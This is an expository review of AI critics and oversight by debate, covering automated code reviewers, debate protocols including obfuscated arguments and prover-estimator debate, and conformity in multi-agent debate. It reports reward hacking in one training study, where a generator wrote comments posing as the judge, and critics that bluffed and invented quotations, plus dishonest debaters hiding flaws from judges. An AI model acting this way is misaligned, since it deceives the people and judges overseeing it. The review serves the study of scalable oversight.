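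Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable figures in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. They examined 98 abandoned pull requests that only automatic reviewers had commented on. In 60 percent of them, at most three in ten comments concerned a substantial problem such as a crash, a security hole or slow code. They identified such comments by keywords, so this measures how often reviewers raised important subjects, not how often they were right. Abandoned pull requests may also attract unusually poor comments.

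Programmers merged 45 percent of the pull requests that only automatic reviewers had commented on and 68 percent of those that only people had commented on. People may spend their time on the more promising pull requests, so the difference doesn't show that automatic review did any harm.

Code known to be correct gives a cleaner test, because any claim that it fails its requirements is false. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) ran such a test and found that models frequently rejected correct programs.

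Detection rates remain low. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran nine reviewers on 174 pull requests that had introduced a known bug into real programs. The best reviewer, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested commercial reviewers, including Codex and Claude Code, on issues that failing tests could confirm, and they found about 40 percent. Neither study tested the newest models.

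Google's Gemini Code Assist came closest to the silent critic in the tests by Pereira and colleagues. Three judge models rated 78 percent of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs, so a team that looked only at comment quality would choose a reviewer that misses most bugs. Some of the other 22 percent of comments may have been true but unimportant, so its rate of false objections could be well below that. Google hasn't disclosed how the reviewer works, and its training reward may not be why it found so few bugs.

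At these detection rates, a review without objections is only weak evidence that the code is correct. If one pull request in five contains a bug and the reviewer finds a third of the bugs, a review without objections lowers the chance of a bug only from 20 to about 14 percent, even if the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for this reason, and Anthropic leaves the approval of pull requests to people.

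Having a model check the objections before anyone reads them seems to help. Pereira and colleagues had each of four models criticise and revise its own review, and both the detection rate and the share of useful comments rose for all four. This kind of self-correction, without outside feedback, often fails on questions with short answers. Here the first reviews missed most of the bugs, so revision could find many more and had few correct findings to lose.

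Models can also filter alarms from other programs. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method judged alarms from an ordinary bug-finding program with 93 to 94 percent accuracy. It missed the company's target of catching 90 percent of the relevant cases, so people still had to review some alarms.

Such filters can fail together. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some of them had explicit instructions to refute it. The error came to light only when someone ran a single test on the software. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a similar safeguard, which checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves. Most summaries and arguments can't be run like a program, so a critic's objections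 to them can be judged only by reasoning.

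## Two models arguing before a judge

The person judging a critic's objection may know less than the critic does. A reader choosing between the 90 percent in the screening paragraph and a critic's 8 percent might side with whichever figure is argued for more confidently. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving each model an opponent that wins by exposing its mistakes, as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Once trained, a model could answer without a debate.

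### How the game works

Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues base this proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than her first answer. The judge therefore follows one line of argument instead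 of weighing every fact about every destination. That line is informative because a strong debater would have raised a better objection if there were one.

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how each turn can narrow the dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and she has to split that half in the same way.

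| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | True counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. With a billion numbers instead of 16, the debate would take about 30 rounds. But Bob has to know in every round which half contains the error.

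### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues compare debate to a result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model may supply evidence for the judge to check, as with a finished sudoku, the judge can handle the larger class NP. If an opponent may then reply, the judge is in effect deciding whether

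∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, whether Alice has a statement *x* about question *q* that survives every reply *y*. More turns extend the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in its small part of the work. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

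Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. In the paper's one experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a simple image classifier. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with language models. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked for the judge whether each quotation appeared in it. This check exposed invented quotations, though debaters could still quote selectively.

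Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time and model judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent when they had neither the story nor any help. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating several arguments and keeping the best one. Judges then became more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

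These experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know whether to trust it. This baseline can be easy to beat. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in one earlier study accepted the adviser's answer about 90 percent of the time. Such a judge would be right in only half of all cases. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore used a judge trained to give realistic probabilities. Training the debaters to win still raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points.

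Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, it only sometimes did better with a debate than when answering alone.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in these experiments, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the difference between the two settings still matters. When the judge can't see the story, a debate supplies evidence as well as criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Someone checking the screening paragraph is in the same position as a judge who can read the story,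 because every number she needs is on the page.

### When nobody can find the false step

Bob won the prime-counting game because he always knew which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. They found this in debates between people about physics questions and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

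Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which no one has published. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above that size other than itself. At least one of these reasons must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing more about the factors. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range into smaller ones. Nearly every small claim that the judge might check will be true, because almost no candidate factor divides the number.

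One debater defends a long argument, and the other insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where. The judge would see much the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic were dishonest. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't consider the RSA example a serious threat, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that amount to a huge search. They worried more about the physics debates, where the dishonest arguments looked like ordinary reasoning. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong,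 many of the subclaims will probably be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

An honest critic can therefore lose even when it knows that the conclusion is wrong. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap in summaries, where a model's estimate that something was wrong could be more informative than the faults it stated. The critic's failure to name a flaw doesn't show that the argument is sound. (A claim can also escape criticism by being vague, which a later section covers.)

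Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Another version of debate avoids this problem by making the debaters write out every step in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long to write out, even when the model's own computation is short.

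### Letting the critic give probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the false step. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true, and Alice earns a small reward that depends on how well his estimate agrees with her answer.
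2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. Alice gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
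5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probability.

With *k* rounds still to come, Alice's average payoff from a round is

*r*<sup>*k*</sup> × *a* × (new probability − old probability),

where *a* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number *r* is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90 percent chance. Alice says that this is too high and divides it into two subclaims, both of which must be true. If Bob gives each an independent chance of 50 percent, he has implied that the claim has only a 25 percent chance. Alice gains 0.65 times the weight for that round.

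Now suppose Alice obfuscates by dividing a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 90 percent chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so his estimates still imply that the main claim is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, and a human decides whether the subclaim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. In the older game, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim and would usually have guessed wrong.

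The drawback is that Bob can also use doubt against a sound argument. If a proof has 100 steps, he can give each a 99 percent chance and still insist that one of them is false. He is off by only one point on each step but completely wrong about the conclusion. The theory therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

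P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*.

A small *ρ* means that the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any small set of subclaims. For the 100-step proof, *ρ* is 100. By contrast, suppose 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Five of the 20 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random five are wrong, each of the 20 has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. It would also be 4 for 200 out of 300 studies.

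Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about debates with *d* levels of division, setting *r* to 1/*ρ*. First, if Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> however Bob plays. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

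where *η* can be small if Bob does enough computation. Apart from that margin, an Alice who is right on 60 percent of questions can earn at most 60 percent of what a fully honest Alice is guaranteed. The second result doesn't require stability. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim with a fragile argument, but on average it doesn't make false claims pay.

The guarantees have practical limits. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256, a weak signal for training. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division. The proof that Bob has a good strategy uses the right answers to construct it, so ordinary training might not find it. The human judgment at the end also has to be reliable. For mathematical proofs, which are often unstable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software that checks every step. Their main theorem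 was wrong at first because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the paper.

### Debates about disputed facts

A judge may also start with a strong opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after talking to one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could question the models, which had reference sources to cite.

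Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. Debate's advantage was largest for people with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1 percent with debate and about 56 percent with an adviser. Sceptics ended at 69.0 percent with debate and 64.3 percent with an adviser, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2), although the caption of one figure gives a much smaller *p*-value.

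The adviser did badly because it was persuasive whether or not it was right. The paper's counts imply that people judged about 84 percent of claims correctly when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37 percent when it argued against it. At those rates, a single adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would beat the debate. The experiment shows that debate protects people from an adviser that misleads them half the time, but not that debate is better than a usually reliable adviser.

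In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy on the specific claim from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

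The two groups started 10 points apart, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The debate group began below chance, so even random guessing would have raised its score to 50 percent. It finished above that, but more than four in ten of its judgments were still wrong.

Model judges with no assigned beliefs started out much more accurate and gained less. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. A single adviser lowered its accuracy by about as much. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. A model that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from a debate, and one debater always argues for the wrong side.

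The evidence that truth has an advantage in these arguments is also mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested models on subjective questions. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but judges who compared arguments side by side gave higher quality ratings to those that went against the models' beliefs. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had a considerable advantage. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time.

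### One critique or a whole debate

Elasky and colleagues used a stronger baseline than an adviser assigned to a random side. Their generator solved a problem and defended the answer it reached. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. The judge, a weaker model, was given the whole problem and decided whether the answer was right.

The table shows how much the judge's score changed when it heard a debate instead of only the generator. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself.

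| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
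| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic in each was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the two sides. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, and because the better critics always appeared with judges that tested their claims, it is unclear whether both conditions are necessary.

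Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later exchanges made no measurable difference, and 94 to 99 percent of verdicts stayed the same. On these tasks, debate worked like an ordinary review by a good critic.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reached a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 problems, and the researchers selected those that a weaker judge rated highest, to approximate training with less compute. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented the loss of accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. On programming and grid puzzles, debate also worked better than giving the generator a comparable amount of extra thinking, though the extra thinking worked better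 on formal mathematics.

### Debate as a training method

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and the clearest test of that so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the generator received a reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. In the debate version, the judge read a short critique and then voted eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The same model played both generator and critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

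Without a critic, the generator soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments written to look as if they came from the judge.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. The two-point gain is small and comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. After the peak, accuracy held up with debate and declined without it. This difference matters more than the gain at the peak, because someone training a model without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

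The critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had a reason to object to everything. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but Kenton and colleagues point out that they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, the critic rarely accepted a solution late in training, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct ones. It often pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

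When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the generator reply made this weaker judge more reliable and improved accuracy, unlike the later exchanges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A reply didn't help with the normal judge. Debate can therefore train a better generator while producing a critic whose objections a reader shouldn't accept without checking.

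Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They don't know why, but suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

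## Models debating each other as equals

In a peer debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote usually decides the joint answer. Unlike in a debate before a judge, each model is generator, critic and judge at once. The debate is meant to let models catch mistakes in one another's drafts. But a model may give up a correct answer because the others disagree with it, or all of them may make the same mistake.

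### The 2023 protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a protocol that later studies build on. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a question separately. Each copy then received the other two answers and was asked to use them as additional information to update its own.

In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model went wrong in its algebra and answered 225 gems, while another correctly answered 595. After reading the second answer, the first copy used the correct figure of 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it answered 595. Its last reply contained no new calculation, so it may have checked the sum or just adopted the other copy's answer.

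The table gives some of the results in percent. Du and colleagues had no vote for the last two tasks in their comparison.

| Task | One answer | One answer, revised alone | Vote among three answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (factual questions) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

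Debate's lead over the vote on word problems was only four of the test's 100 questions. Its lead in arithmetic was much larger. Sometimes every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do. But groups also settled on wrong answers and confidently affirmed them. Du and colleagues found that the copies agreed with each other rather readily, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers delayed agreement and improved the final answers.

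### What a fair comparison requires

The vote in that table used three answers, while the debate generated at least six. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, which uses the same amount of computation to generate independent answers from one model and takes the most common one. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), self-consistency alone raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points in the work that introduced it.

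Suppose a model solves a problem on 60 percent of attempts and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of nine independent attempts is right 73 percent of the time. If the model succeeds on only 40 percent of attempts, the majority is right 27 percent of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen, so it corrects occasional mistakes but not regular ones.

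Huang and colleagues found that debate did no better than self-consistency on GSM8K when both used the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 open models, most of them small. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

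| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Only the difference between debate and voting on CommonSenseQA was statistically significant. During debate, copies changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse, but voting gained as much without any exchange between copies. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because each copy read the others' answers in every round.

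The same held for teams of three different models. They scored 88.4 percent after debating, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same models scored 89.4 percent. Using different models helped, but voting was enough to get that benefit without debate.

Technical limits can distort such comparisons. In one comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate at first scored 1.8 points lower than voting. Some debates ran so long that the transcript left the models no room to answer, and the scoring counted their empty replies as wrong. The difference disappeared when the models had more room.

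*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from debate when the number of tokens is fixed. Tokens that a model uses to read its peers' messages are no longer available for its own reasoning. In the paper's mathematical model, self-consistency therefore does at least as well as debate, unless those messages contain something that raises the best accuracy the model could reach by thinking longer.

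Some comparisons at equal compute do favour debate. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, measured compute by estimated running time instead of the number of answers. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3 percent with one answer, 68.7 with a vote among ten, and 70.0 when four copies debated for two rounds. A related method, in which several copies repeatedly combine one another's drafts and a final copy writes the answer, scored 71.4.

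Each score has an uncertainty of about 3 points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points over the vote could be chance. Each score also comes from the best of several configurations tried on the same questions. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend the vote for budgets up to three times that of a single answer. They found no reliable benefit from more than two rounds of debate. Similarly, Ferreira and colleagues found that nearly all the gain came from the first exchange.

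*RedDebate* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate in making responses safer. Three turns of debate left fewer unsafe responses than one model's repeated self-critique, even when both generated the same number of tokens. That comparison doesn't count the tokens the debaters read, and its baseline is self-critique, which is often weaker than a vote.

### Ten copies of a small model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with solitary revision. Ten copies of the same model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In solitary revision, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the content of the other copies' arguments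 matters. All three conditions ended with a vote.

GSM-Hard contains word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the ratio of tokens used in debate to tokens used in solitary revision, calculated from the paper's token counts.

| Model | Test | One copy, first answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solitary revision | Relative cost of debate |
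|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 2.7 |

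Solitary revision scored higher than debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The paper's summary gives a relative cost of 2.1 to 3.4. Unrelated reasoning also beat debate in five of the six rows, so the copies seem to have gained little from arguments about the problem. However, the unrelated solutions were coherent and may have supplied useful calculation methods.

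The large gains from solitary revision are consistent with the earlier evidence that models often fail to correct themselves. Part of the gains came from the vote among ten copies, and the first prompt also limited answers to four lines. When a single copy of Qwen was allowed a longer answer and told to check its work, it scored 43.5 percent on GSM-Hard in one attempt. On MMLU-Hard, it used about 600 tokens and scored 66.7 percent, which matched the score of ten copies revising alone and beat a debate that used 17,401 tokens.

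Debate did the most damage to Ministral on GSM-Hard. By the last round, copies of the model that had the right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading the others. In 100 cases across three runs of 100 problems, revising alone produced the right answer and debate did not. In 56 of those cases, most of the copies were right before the debate.

### How a vote loses the right answer

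Copies of a model that start with the correct answer can also switch to a wrong one if they are in the minority. This could happen if ten copies work out the chance of illness in the screening paragraph, most get it wrong, and each round moves a few toward the most common answer.

| Stage | Copies answering 90 percent | Copies answering 8 percent (correct) | Copies answering 80 percent | Result of the vote |
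|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 90 percent |
| After one exchange | 8 | 1 | 1 | 90 percent |
| After two exchanges | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 percent |

The vote is wrong from the start, but a reader can at least tell from the first split that the question is difficult. After two exchanges the split is gone, so the wrong answer looks certain.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measure lost answers with the "oracle gap", the share of problems for which at least one copy has the right answer minus the share that the team gets right. The gap reached 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one copy was right on 53.0 percent of problems and the team on 20.7 percent. The measure is flawed because it can fall when a debate gets worse. In the example, the right answer is present but outvoted after the first exchange, so the question adds to the gap. After the second exchange, no copy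 has the right answer, so the question no longer adds to it.

Models that revise alone also show a large gap. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after solitary revision than after debate for all three models. For Llama, it was 41.7 points compared with 24.3. Copies that revise alone give more varied answers, so one of them is more likely to be right by luck. Ten random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 94 percent of the time.

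The paper's figure for conformity appears to include copies that had agreed with the majority all along. The paper reports that up to 85.5 percent of copies adopted the majority's answer, and describes this as abandoning their own reasoning. That figure comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where an average of 87.2 percent of copies already shared their team's most common answer before reading anything.

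Comparing debate with solitary revision gives better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, 67.6 percent of Llama's copies gave the same answer after debate and 46.5 percent did after solitary revision, yet the debating teams were no more accurate. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 32B, agreement after debate reached 96.5 percent, but accuracy was 58.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent after solitary revision. Using a larger model of the same type didn't solve the problem.

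### Hostile instructions and unchanged opinions

Telling the models to disagree is an obvious remedy for too much agreement. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tried this with newer models on 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Committees of two or three members used GPT-5.6 models, sometimes together with Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. Each member chose an answer and gave its reasons, then replied to another member. For each turn, Qian assigned a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

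The instructions strongly affected what the models wrote. Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3 percent of hostile ones. A separate model read a sample of the replies without these labels and gave the same rating in 82 to 92 percent of cases. But a member's last choice matched its first in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons.

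On one question, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but disputed its claims that everyone should go to university and that doing so is a basic right. Inkling conceded both points and kept its choice. The exchange improved Inkling's argument, but a count of changed choices doesn't measure that improvement.

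Qian also privately told some members to oppose the other member's conclusion. Members who received these attacks changed their choice in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in ordinary debates. Their reports of strong agreement fell from 50.0 to 6.3 percent. The attacks did weaken Qwen's support for its own earlier statement, which it rated 5.54 out of 7 after reading an attack and 6.76 after reading neutral filler.

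These results don't show that the models are stubborn, because many members probably held the same view from the start and had no reason to switch. Even without an instruction about tone, members reported strong agreement with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they answered. In the forced attacks, the recipient could also see the attacker's original answer, which may have made the attack less convincing. Still, an instruction to be hostile clearly produces more criticism of the same positions, so a user who asks for a hostile review can't treat its harshness as evidence that the draft is bad.

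### Why one study finds conformity and the other doesn't

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Bertalanič and Fortuna counted copies that ended up with the majority's answer, while Qian counted members that changed their choice. A group that agrees from the start scores high on the first measure and low on the second.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found this combination when they tested a reasoning model, a version of Qwen3 8B. Its copies changed their answers in only 2.2 to 6.1 percent of cases per round, close to the 4.1 to 5.2 percent per turn that Qian found in two-member committees. Yet 93.8 to 97.4 percent of the copies matched the majority, the highest conformity of any model in the paper. The two measures therefore give opposite impressions of how readily the model yields.

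The models also behaved differently. The small models without long reasoning changed their answers in roughly 20 to 70 percent of cases. Each debated nine other copies of itself on problems it often couldn't solve, so many had no well-founded answer to defend. Qian's members reasoned before replying and debated one or two others. Their questions had no right answer, so no calculation could settle a dispute. The two studies differ in all these ways, and it is unknown which difference matters most.

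Reasoning models may also benefit more from debate. The Qwen3 model scored 90.0 percent on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87.0 percent after revising alone, but on GSM-Hard it scored 72.0 percent after debate and 73.6 percent after revising alone. Each test had 100 questions, so these differences amount to two or three questions.

### When two critics miss the same error

Debate can't correct an error that all the models make, even if they neither conform too readily nor cling to their answers. Using models from different developers should help, if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

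| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure based on the models' probabilities. The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting to anyone. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to make the same mistakes. But a tempting error that both models accept does the same harm to someone relying on the second model, whatever caused it.

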